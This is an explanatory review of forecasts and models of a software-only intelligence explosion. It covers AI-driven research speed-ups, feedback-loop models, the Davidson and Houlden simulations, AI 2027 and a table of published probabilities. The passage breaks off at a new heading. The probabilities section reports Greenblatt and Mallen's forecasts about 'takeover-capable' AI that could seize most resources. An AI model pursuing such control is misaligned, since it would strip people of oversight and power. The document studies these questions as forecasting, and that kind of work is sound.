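OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Output in every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning remained a very small fraction. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. AI seems to have removed a source of delay in fixing experiments.

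### Why code volume and self-reports mislead

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that would not have been worth the trouble before, such as a tool for a single experiment, so the average line may be less valuable even if it is just as well written.

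Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the figure still implies a large gain. In a note, Kwa assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as before, and finds that researcher uplift from coding agents alone is above two in every model considered. As a simple illustration, suppose that coding takes a third of a researcher's time, as it did before, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other tasks, is 1. An eightfold increase in code then raises research output by a factor of the cube root of 8, which is 2. If coding took a quarter of the time, the factor would be about 1.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion.

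The assumption about quality is easy to doubt. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A company that merges code faster than it can review it may have to fix that code later.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are no more reliable. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

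The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it concerns models from early 2025 and developers working on code they already knew very well. The more lasting result is that the developers believed the models had sped them up, even after doing the work.

METR began a repeat of the trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for newcomers, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or did not submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to define the time spent on any one task. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed.

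Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work because of AI, and a 3-fold increase in speed. Gains in speed usually overstate gains in value, because some of the tasks people finish faster are ones they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3-fold in March 2025, when participants in the first trial also believed AI was helping them but were working more slowly with it. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported.

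Claims from inside the companies are larger still. Anthropic appeared to endorse the claim that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that Anthropic would then have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

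The published multipliers describe quite different things.

| Quantity | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity at Anthropic | About 12 | Informal staff reports, cited by Cotra |
| Labour uplift needed for a doubled pace | About 10 | Calculation by Cotra |
| Merged code per engineer per day | 8 | Anthropic's records |
| Speed of work with AI tools | 3 | Survey by METR |
| Researcher uplift from coding agents | Above 2 | Calculation by METR from code volume |
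| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 | Assessment by METR |
| Value of work with AI tools | 1.4 to 2 | Survey by METR |

A tenfold gain in labour can produce only a 1.9-fold gain in the growth of capabilities, because chips and diminishing returns limit how much extra labour speeds up progress. The eightfold rise in code is not a measure of AI progress, since it leaves out all the steps between writing code and improving capabilities.

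In an August 2026 note for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models. These records count finished results, so they don't depend on how productive people feel. But the count can also rise because more people are searching or because they have more chips, and the algorithms that matter most to AI companies may never become public.

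### Nine per cent against fifteen

Whether the loop could sustain itself depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the next round of research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how large that effect would need to be, measuring capability with the public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined estimates of the return to research with estimates of how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They found that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

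They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a model has to gain about eight points on the index to double research productivity, compared with five points at 15%. Dividing 9 by 15 gives about 0.6 for the product of their three elasticities, which has to exceed 1.

The 9% estimate is based on AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. If they overestimate this, the true figure is lower and the loop is further from the 15% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. A faster rate would mean higher returns to research and a lower threshold.

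Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the return has been increasing lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They published their calculation seven weeks before METR's assessment. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, as Cotra thinks, the 9% figure may already be out of date.

The companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing there, how the companies divide research budgets between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running models for research. METR saw information at Anthropic that it could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

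### A doubled pace while the chips multiplied

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not ordinary growth, which continued throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The software-only hypothesis concerns what would happen without this growth.

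A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress while outside inputs keep growing. Call the product of the three elasticities p, and let g_X be the yearly growth in research effort that comes from hiring and new chips. With r again standing for the return to research, and with all of these constant, software efficiency settles into a long-run growth rate of

g_A = r × g_X / (1 − p)

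With no feedback, p is 0 and growth is r × g_X. When p is 0.5, each software improvement produces half of the research effort needed to keep up the pace, and growth is twice as fast as without feedback. If the supply of new chips and staff then stopped, g_X and long-run growth would both be zero. The table shows both effects, with β set to 1.

| Strength of the loop (p) | Pace of software progress while outside inputs grow (no feedback = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last if outside inputs stop growing |
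|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% longer |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% longer |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 32% longer |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15% longer |
| 1 | No steady pace, growth keeps accelerating | The same |

Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to explain a doubled overall pace, which corresponds to a p of 0.6 to 0.67. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a similar value, 0.6, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The formula describes the rate at which growth eventually settles, whereas Anthropic's acceleration is about a year old and AI's contribution has been rising throughout. A loop that had recently crossed the threshold could have produced the same benchmark scores over that year.

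METR's result is thus good evidence that AI now feeds back into its own development, but only weakly indicates what that feedback could do on its own. Suppose p is 0.5 and software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when a company stops adding chips and staff. The next doubling would take about 6.4 months, the second 9 months, and the third more than a year. If p had already risen above 1, each doubling would instead be shorter than the last, even on the same chips.

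## Simulations of how large and how long

If the loop crossed the threshold on fixed chips, the resulting burst of progress could be measured in three ways that people often conflate. Peak speed is the fastest pace of progress, total progress is how much AI has improved by the time the burst fades, and calendar time is how long that takes. A burst can reach an extreme speed for a few days and still achieve less than a slower one that lasts for years.

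Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate all three. They measure progress in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both software and new chips. "Three years in one" means that software alone achieves in a year what software and chips together used to achieve in three.

### Thirty fast copies of every researcher

The simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or catch up with the results. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently been doubling every three months, counting each gain in capability as the number of extra AI copies it is worth.

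The arrival of the AI researchers immediately makes software progress 8 times as fast in the median case, a modest gain for 900 times as much thinking. In a simple version of the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication and multiplies the pace by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers suggested factors between 10 and 28, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

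After the initial jump, each doubling time follows from the last:

T_(i+1) = T_i × 2^(q(1/r_i − 1))

T_i is the length of doubling i, and r_i is the return to research effort at that point. Doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^q, so at the median q of 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress about 23% faster. r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every doubling, reaching zero when software cannot improve any further. In the median case, software reaches that limit after eleven years' worth of progress.

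### A run with the median inputs

The first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. With these values, the equations give the following run.

| Total progress (years) | Months elapsed | Return to research (r) | Current pace (years of progress per year) |
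|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 26.4 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Progress speeds up for less than five months, until r drops below 1. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress. After about 29 months, software is improving no faster than it did under human researchers. By then it has made about six years of progress, a little more than half the distance to the ceiling.

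Most of the first year's progress depends on the feedback loop, even though the peak pace is only a third faster than the starting pace. Without the loop, ideas would still get harder to find, but the workforce would stay the same. If the first AI researchers never improved, the first year would bring at most about 1.4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Six years of progress correspond to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden, using estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that such an increase could turn 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable systems, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

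### The inputs that matter most

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Software produced at least three years of progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years in 18%. It produced the same amounts within four months in 41% and 12% of runs, respectively. They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works.

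The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while leaving the others at their medians. With all inputs at their medians, the simulation gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

| Input | Median | Range | First-year progress at the low end (years) | First-year progress at the high end (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 8 | 2 to 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Return to research (r) at the start | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
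| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 11 | 6 to 16 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Response to more labour (q) | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

A larger initial speed-up takes the simulation through the same stages in less time. With an initial speed-up of 32, it goes through them four times as fast as in the median case. The pace peaks after about five weeks at 21 years of progress per year, but the first year as a whole brings only 6.7 years of progress because most of the slowdown also happens in that year.

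A higher r makes the burst accelerate more steeply and for longer. With r at 3.6, software reaches its ceiling in under nine months. The median run fades long before reaching the ceiling, so the ceiling matters little there, but it limits the most aggressive runs. Some of the peak speeds in those runs are hard to believe. With r at 2.4, software would briefly double every five hours, which would leave almost no time to run an experiment.

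Davidson and Houlden derived a starting r of 1.2 from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled that estimate to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable, then raised it to 4 to include gains from post-training and scaffolding. They lowered it to 3 to account for the lack of new chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because past researchers could pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which a company with fixed hardware could not. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because software will be closer to its ceiling by the time AI can do all of the research.

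Two of these steps are in dispute. To account for the lack of new chips, Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill divided their own estimates by three. Dividing by three in this chain would give a starting r of about 0.5. Progress would slow from the first day, and the first year would bring about 1.3 years of progress. The other disputed step is the correction for fixed hardware scale, which may be too large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do. Davidson uses invented numbers for this argument and asks companies to publish the real ones. Dropping the correction would give a starting r of about 2.1 and nearly ten years of progress in the first year.

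The random draws also leave out some important uncertainty. In every run, r falls in a straight line as software doubles. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it could instead fall much earlier, if further progress needs huge experiments, or hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of its ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, the median run would cover all eleven years of progress in ten and a half months. Davidson and Houlden also set σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at 1, so a shortage of chips slows the burst without capping its speed.

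The simulation is most useful for showing what a given set of assumptions implies. For example, someone who accepts the eightfold initial speed-up but thinks r will start at 0.6 should still expect about a year and a half of progress in the first year, with the pace falling throughout. More runs cannot show whether 0.6 or 1.2 is right. The 57% is the share of runs that reach three years of progress, given ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose partly by judgement.

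Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for retraining moved the shares by only a percentage point or two. In the other version, AI assistance builds up over five years before full automation, and the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They think this is because that version also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### How far software could improve

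Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. The AI would then need to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning with the same amount of computation. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they estimate that this gap is between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

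They also list seven ways an artificial learner could learn better than a human, and guess at the size of each gain.

| Advantage over a human learner | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the network | 10× to 100,000× |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3× to 10× |
| Better data | 3× to 300× |
| Fewer physical constraints than a brain | 3× to 100× |
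| Combining and extending the traits that make some people cleverer | 3× to 10× |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3× to 10× |

These gains multiply to between about 7,000-fold and 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to ten billion-fold. Adding the gap between the first automated researcher and a person puts the ceiling 6 to 16 tenfold gains away. They treat each tenfold gain as a year of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

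The most uncertain item, the amount of data, comes from Chinchilla, a scaling law for language models. It implies that a network learns most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. By that standard, a much smaller brain that learned for much longer could do as well with far less computation. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts this extrapolation, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The other six items multiply to between about 700-fold and 900 million-fold.

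Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that even the low estimate of the ceiling, a millionfold gain in training efficiency, would be far larger than any gain on record. The list also describes what an ideal learner might achieve, without showing that AI researchers could find those improvements with a fixed number of chips for experiments.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In *AI 2027*, published a few months earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a more dramatic scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

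The AI 2027 takeoff forecast divided the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it and how much AI would speed them up. Their median estimate for the first part of the path, from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, was eight months. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate this part of the path with six years of progress, which takes more than two years in their median simulation. About 20% of their simulations are faster than the AI 2027 forecast.

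The AI Futures Project, which includes several of the scenario's authors, has since replaced that forecast with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation begins before AI has automated coding and lets the company's compute keep growing. It models coding and research taste separately. Automated coding helps a company run experiments sooner, but the gains shrink as the experiments wait for chips. A fast takeoff therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

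The forecasters estimate this from how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than typical researchers do, and from how quickly AI has gone from below-average to top human performance on other tasks. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 0.248 doublings, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas uses up 0.315. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of r, about 0.79. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take about 20% longer than the last.

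The other two forecasts can be expressed in the same way.

| Forecast | Equivalent r | Length of each doubling of the research speed-up, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 1.56 to 2.77 | 22% to 36% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden, median at the start | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.79 | About 20% longer |

The median loop in the AI Futures Model would thus fade with a fixed stock of chips, but results vary widely. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027. These percentages do not account for any ceiling on intelligence.

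When the simulations include growing compute, 26% of runs using the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, go from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% do so within three years. Some runs take months, while in others the burst of progress fades and superintelligence comes only after more chips are added. Because new chips can lead to superintelligence even when the software feedback loop is too weak to do so alone, these shares are not estimates for a software-only explosion.

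More compute can also produce large progress without a burst. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and keeps compute growing at its current rate. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an August revision to the AI Futures Model. The model now simulates the training run needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gives each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum between automated coding and AI that matches top experts in nearly every field, in case the model leaves out steps that must happen in sequence.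 Halstead also randomly caps many of the longer takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because AI might speed up chip production.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the revised model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then.

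Lifland and colleagues then kept only the small share of simulations that happened to match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those runs, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May 2026, because that implies slower growth from May to November than the matching runs typically showed. They could not establish why the model had been wrong, so the error may still affect what the matching runs project next.

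## Published probabilities

Few researchers have published a probability of a software-only intelligence explosion, and their estimates measure different things. Some are probabilities that an explosion is feasible, while others are probabilities that one would happen. Most are conditional on AI already doing all AI research. The progress required to count as an explosion ranges from any acceleration to ten years of progress in one year.

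Eth and Davidson gave their estimate in a footnote to Forethought's 2025 analysis, and Davidson and Houlden took theirs from their simulation. Greenblatt and Mallen, both of Redwood Research, gave several estimates in an online discussion in early 2025. Anson Ho, who leans towards expecting no explosion, gave one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The only survey in the table is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of 18 people conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute.

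| Source and date | Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | A software-only singularity is feasible and brings more than a 500-fold gain in effective compute above trend | Compute for AI research stays fixed | About 50% |
| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | Developers could build AI capable of taking over before AI labour has raised chip production more than tenfold above trend | AI surpasses top human experts before 2040 | About 75% |
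| Greenblatt and Mallen, early 2025 | Developers actually do so | Not stated separately | About 60% |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson), March 2025 | Software alone produces fast, accelerating progress | Full automation, fixed hardware, no human choices that prevent it | 30–60% |
| Davidson, 2025 | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year | Existing hardware | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Software progress accelerates after the initial speed-up | Full automation, fixed compute, no pauses | About 60% |
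| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | At least three years of progress in one year (in four months) | The same | About 60% (40%) |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | At least ten years of progress in one year (in four months) | The same | About 20% (10%) |
| METR pilot, 8 experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, counting new chips | Before 2029 | 20% (median) |
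| METR pilot, 10 superforecasters, August 2025 | The same | Before 2029 | 8% (median) |
| Epoch AI (Ho), 2026 | Software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year | AI research is automated | About 15% |

The claim that automation would make AI progress faster is much less disputed, and none of these probabilities is for that claim. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster progress would be without an explosion, if compute kept growing at a constant exponential rate.

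### From evidence to a percentage

Eth and Davidson's 30–60% is an overall judgement that rests mainly on r, the returns to research effort. The estimates of r they reviewed ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to about 4 for algorithms in general, with 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for post-training and new abilities, they arrived at a range of about 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of that lower range on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with a probability near a half. They hesitated to publish a number because they did not want readers to anchor on it.

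Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of acceleration follows almost directly from the distribution they chose for r in their simulation, which is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6. That distribution puts about 58% of the probability above r = 1. Halving both ends of the range would reduce this to 27%.

The same simulation gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates and about 60% that three years of progress occur in one year, but either can happen without the other. With an initial speed-up of 2 and an r of 1.2, progress accelerates, but the first year brings only 1.1 years of progress. With an initial speed-up of 32 and an r of 0.8, progress slows from the start, yet software still makes three years of progress in under seven months.

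The probabilities of the largest explosions are the least reliable. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits of software is far larger than the range they used. A wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions.

Greenblatt's 50% estimate began with a rough calculation. Each year, software was becoming three to four times as efficient, hardware was growing about fourfold, and research labour was growing about 1.6-fold after an allowance for duplicated effort. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

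The first version of the calculation favoured an explosion, but Greenblatt later acknowledged an error in it. Putting the same inputs into the formula that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, with software improving 3.5-fold a year, gives an r of about 1.5. Holding compute fixed lowers this to 0.9, just below the threshold. Greenblatt then came to think that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency might be worth about two doublings of research labour, which would raise the result to about 1.8. Because this one uncertain conversion can move the result across the threshold, 50% is a reasonable summary of the calculation.

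The 75% and 60% figures concern a broader event. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25% chance of gaining control of most resources, alone or with human allies, assuming nobody else had powerful AI. A developer might build such a system without an explosion, by buying more of the chips that factories can already make or through a one-time acceleration in software. An explosion might also be too slow to produce such a system before chip production had multiplied.

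One reader objected that today's AI might already meet the definition, because a company or country with sole access to powerful AI would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic but thought the reader's alternatives were worse.

If the 75% and the 60% share the same condition, they imply that developers would take this route in four out of five cases where it was feasible. Greenblatt and Mallen reason that multiplying chip production is slow and difficult, so a developer that could do without it probably would. The 50% for a software-only singularity is only the probability that one is feasible, so the probability that one happens should be lower.

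Ho's 15% is also an overall judgement. It weighs the faster pace of software progress against the gains that depend on larger training runs. Ho finds an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out. In a reply to a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho specified that the efficiency in question is training compute efficiency.

### The pilot study

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about effective compute, a measurable quantity that counts both new chips and better software, and avoided the word "explosion". Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Because ordinary benchmarks cannot compare models of very different ability, the two organizations based the question on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge each model's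 economic value.

Experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely to be the cause and that post-training was the most likely area for a rapid acceleration.

The participants then estimated the same probability under several hypothetical test results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks changed neither group's estimates much, since many participants already expected it by 2027. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

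The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, which included a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when the groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become generally as capable as people. The superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

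With so few participants, replacing one or two of them could have changed either median. Only five of the eight experts had a research background or an advanced degree in a relevant field, and METR does not consider them representative of AI specialists. On several questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found that nearly all forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it most. This is only indirect evidence about the hypothesis, because companies were adding chips throughout that period.

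### Converting estimates to a common event

Davidson and Houlden's 57% (before rounding) and Ho's 15% are probabilities for different amounts of progress. Davidson and Houlden's figure is for three years of progress in one. They count each tenfold gain as a year, so three years of progress on fixed chips means a thousandfold gain in training efficiency. Ho's event requires a 100,000-fold gain, or five years of progress by the same measure.

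The simulation gives 57% for three years of progress and 18% for ten. Interpolating between them gives about 46% for five years on a linear scale and about 40% on a logarithmic one. Using Ho's amount of progress therefore removes 11 to 17 points of the 42-point gap, or roughly a third. Most of the rest is a real disagreement about how much could be achieved with limited compute. Ho does not explicitly hold the number of chips fixed. If anything, this makes Ho's event easier to reach and the remaining disagreement slightly larger.

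Davidson's estimate in the 2025 work on compute bottlenecks is much closer to Ho's. It gives a 10–40% probability of the same 100,000-fold gain within a year, a range that includes Ho's 15%. The simulation gives a higher figure partly because it assumes that a shortage of compute slows progress without capping it.

Measuring gains in years of software progress would cause the same confusion, because estimates of the yearly rate differ. A 100,000-fold gain is about ten years of progress at Davidson and Houlden's rate, but five at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

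The gap between the 57% and the pilot experts' 20% has a different cause, mainly that the 57% assumes full automation, while the 20% includes the chance that it does not arrive in time. When the experts supposed that a panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers, their answer rose above 50%, which is hard to distinguish from 57% in a sample of eight. The two events involve similar amounts of progress. Both require roughly three times the old pace, though the pilot's has to last for two years. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, software makes a little under six years of progress in the first two years, and new chips at the usual rate would add about one more.

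An unconditional probability also depends on the chance of full automation. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from about 15%. Multiplying this by the 50% for feasibility gives a probability of just under 15% that AI research is fully automated by then and an explosion is feasible.

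That product is the joint probability only if the two questions are independent, which they probably aren't. Forethought argues that earlier full automation would leave software more room to improve, making r more likely to be above 1. If so, the joint probability should be somewhat higher than 15%. The two estimates are also more than a year apart, and both predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

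### Revisions after METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which led several forecasters to revise their views. Most of the new figures are about when AI will take over AI research, and few cover what would happen afterwards if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two questions separately. Davidson made a strong update towards earlier automation and a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion, without giving a new probability for either. The moderate update combines three judgements:

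- More capable AI adds much more research labour than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the benchmark index had brought a surprisingly large increase.
- Extra labour adds slightly more to total research effort than Davidson had thought. The doubled pace counts against the view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
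- Research effort produces a bit more progress than Davidson had thought, since factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable" and that the evidence could still go either way.

The AI Futures Project made a larger revision. In August, its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They give a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

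These forecasts are overall judgements based on several calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives a date of July or September 2027 for the AI researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of work it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. None of these three calculations assumes that automation will speed up progress any further. Someone could therefore accept a date in 2027 and still expect progress to slow afterwards if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

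Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but gives no probability that it will.

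## Where sceptics and proponents disagree

Most of the sceptics discussed here accept that AI speeds up AI research but doubt that this speedup will compound enough to cause an explosion. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, leans towards the sceptics but argues that their best arguments concern speed and scale, not direction. Self-improvement could be slower and produce more uneven results than proponents expect, even if they are right about where AI is heading.

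### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself only if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. This estimate implies a product of about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 in Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration.

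Naam's follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), cites evidence from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore came with about 7% more experiments. That is a small increase, but a company can't run more experiments than its chips allow, however many tokens it uses. Agents can also help by choosing better experiments, which the number of experiments doesn't measure.

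In September Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment in November found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate. In the steady-growth formula applied to Anthropic earlier, a product of 0.2 makes software progress only 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback, whereas Cotra thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is needed to explain the doubling. Extra chips for experiments could account for some of the gap. But even a product of 0.6 is below the threshold, so Naam could be right that the loop does not yet sustain itself even if the estimate is wrong.

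*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Rising costs are still compatible with an explosion as long as r stays above 1 once AI does all of the research.

### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

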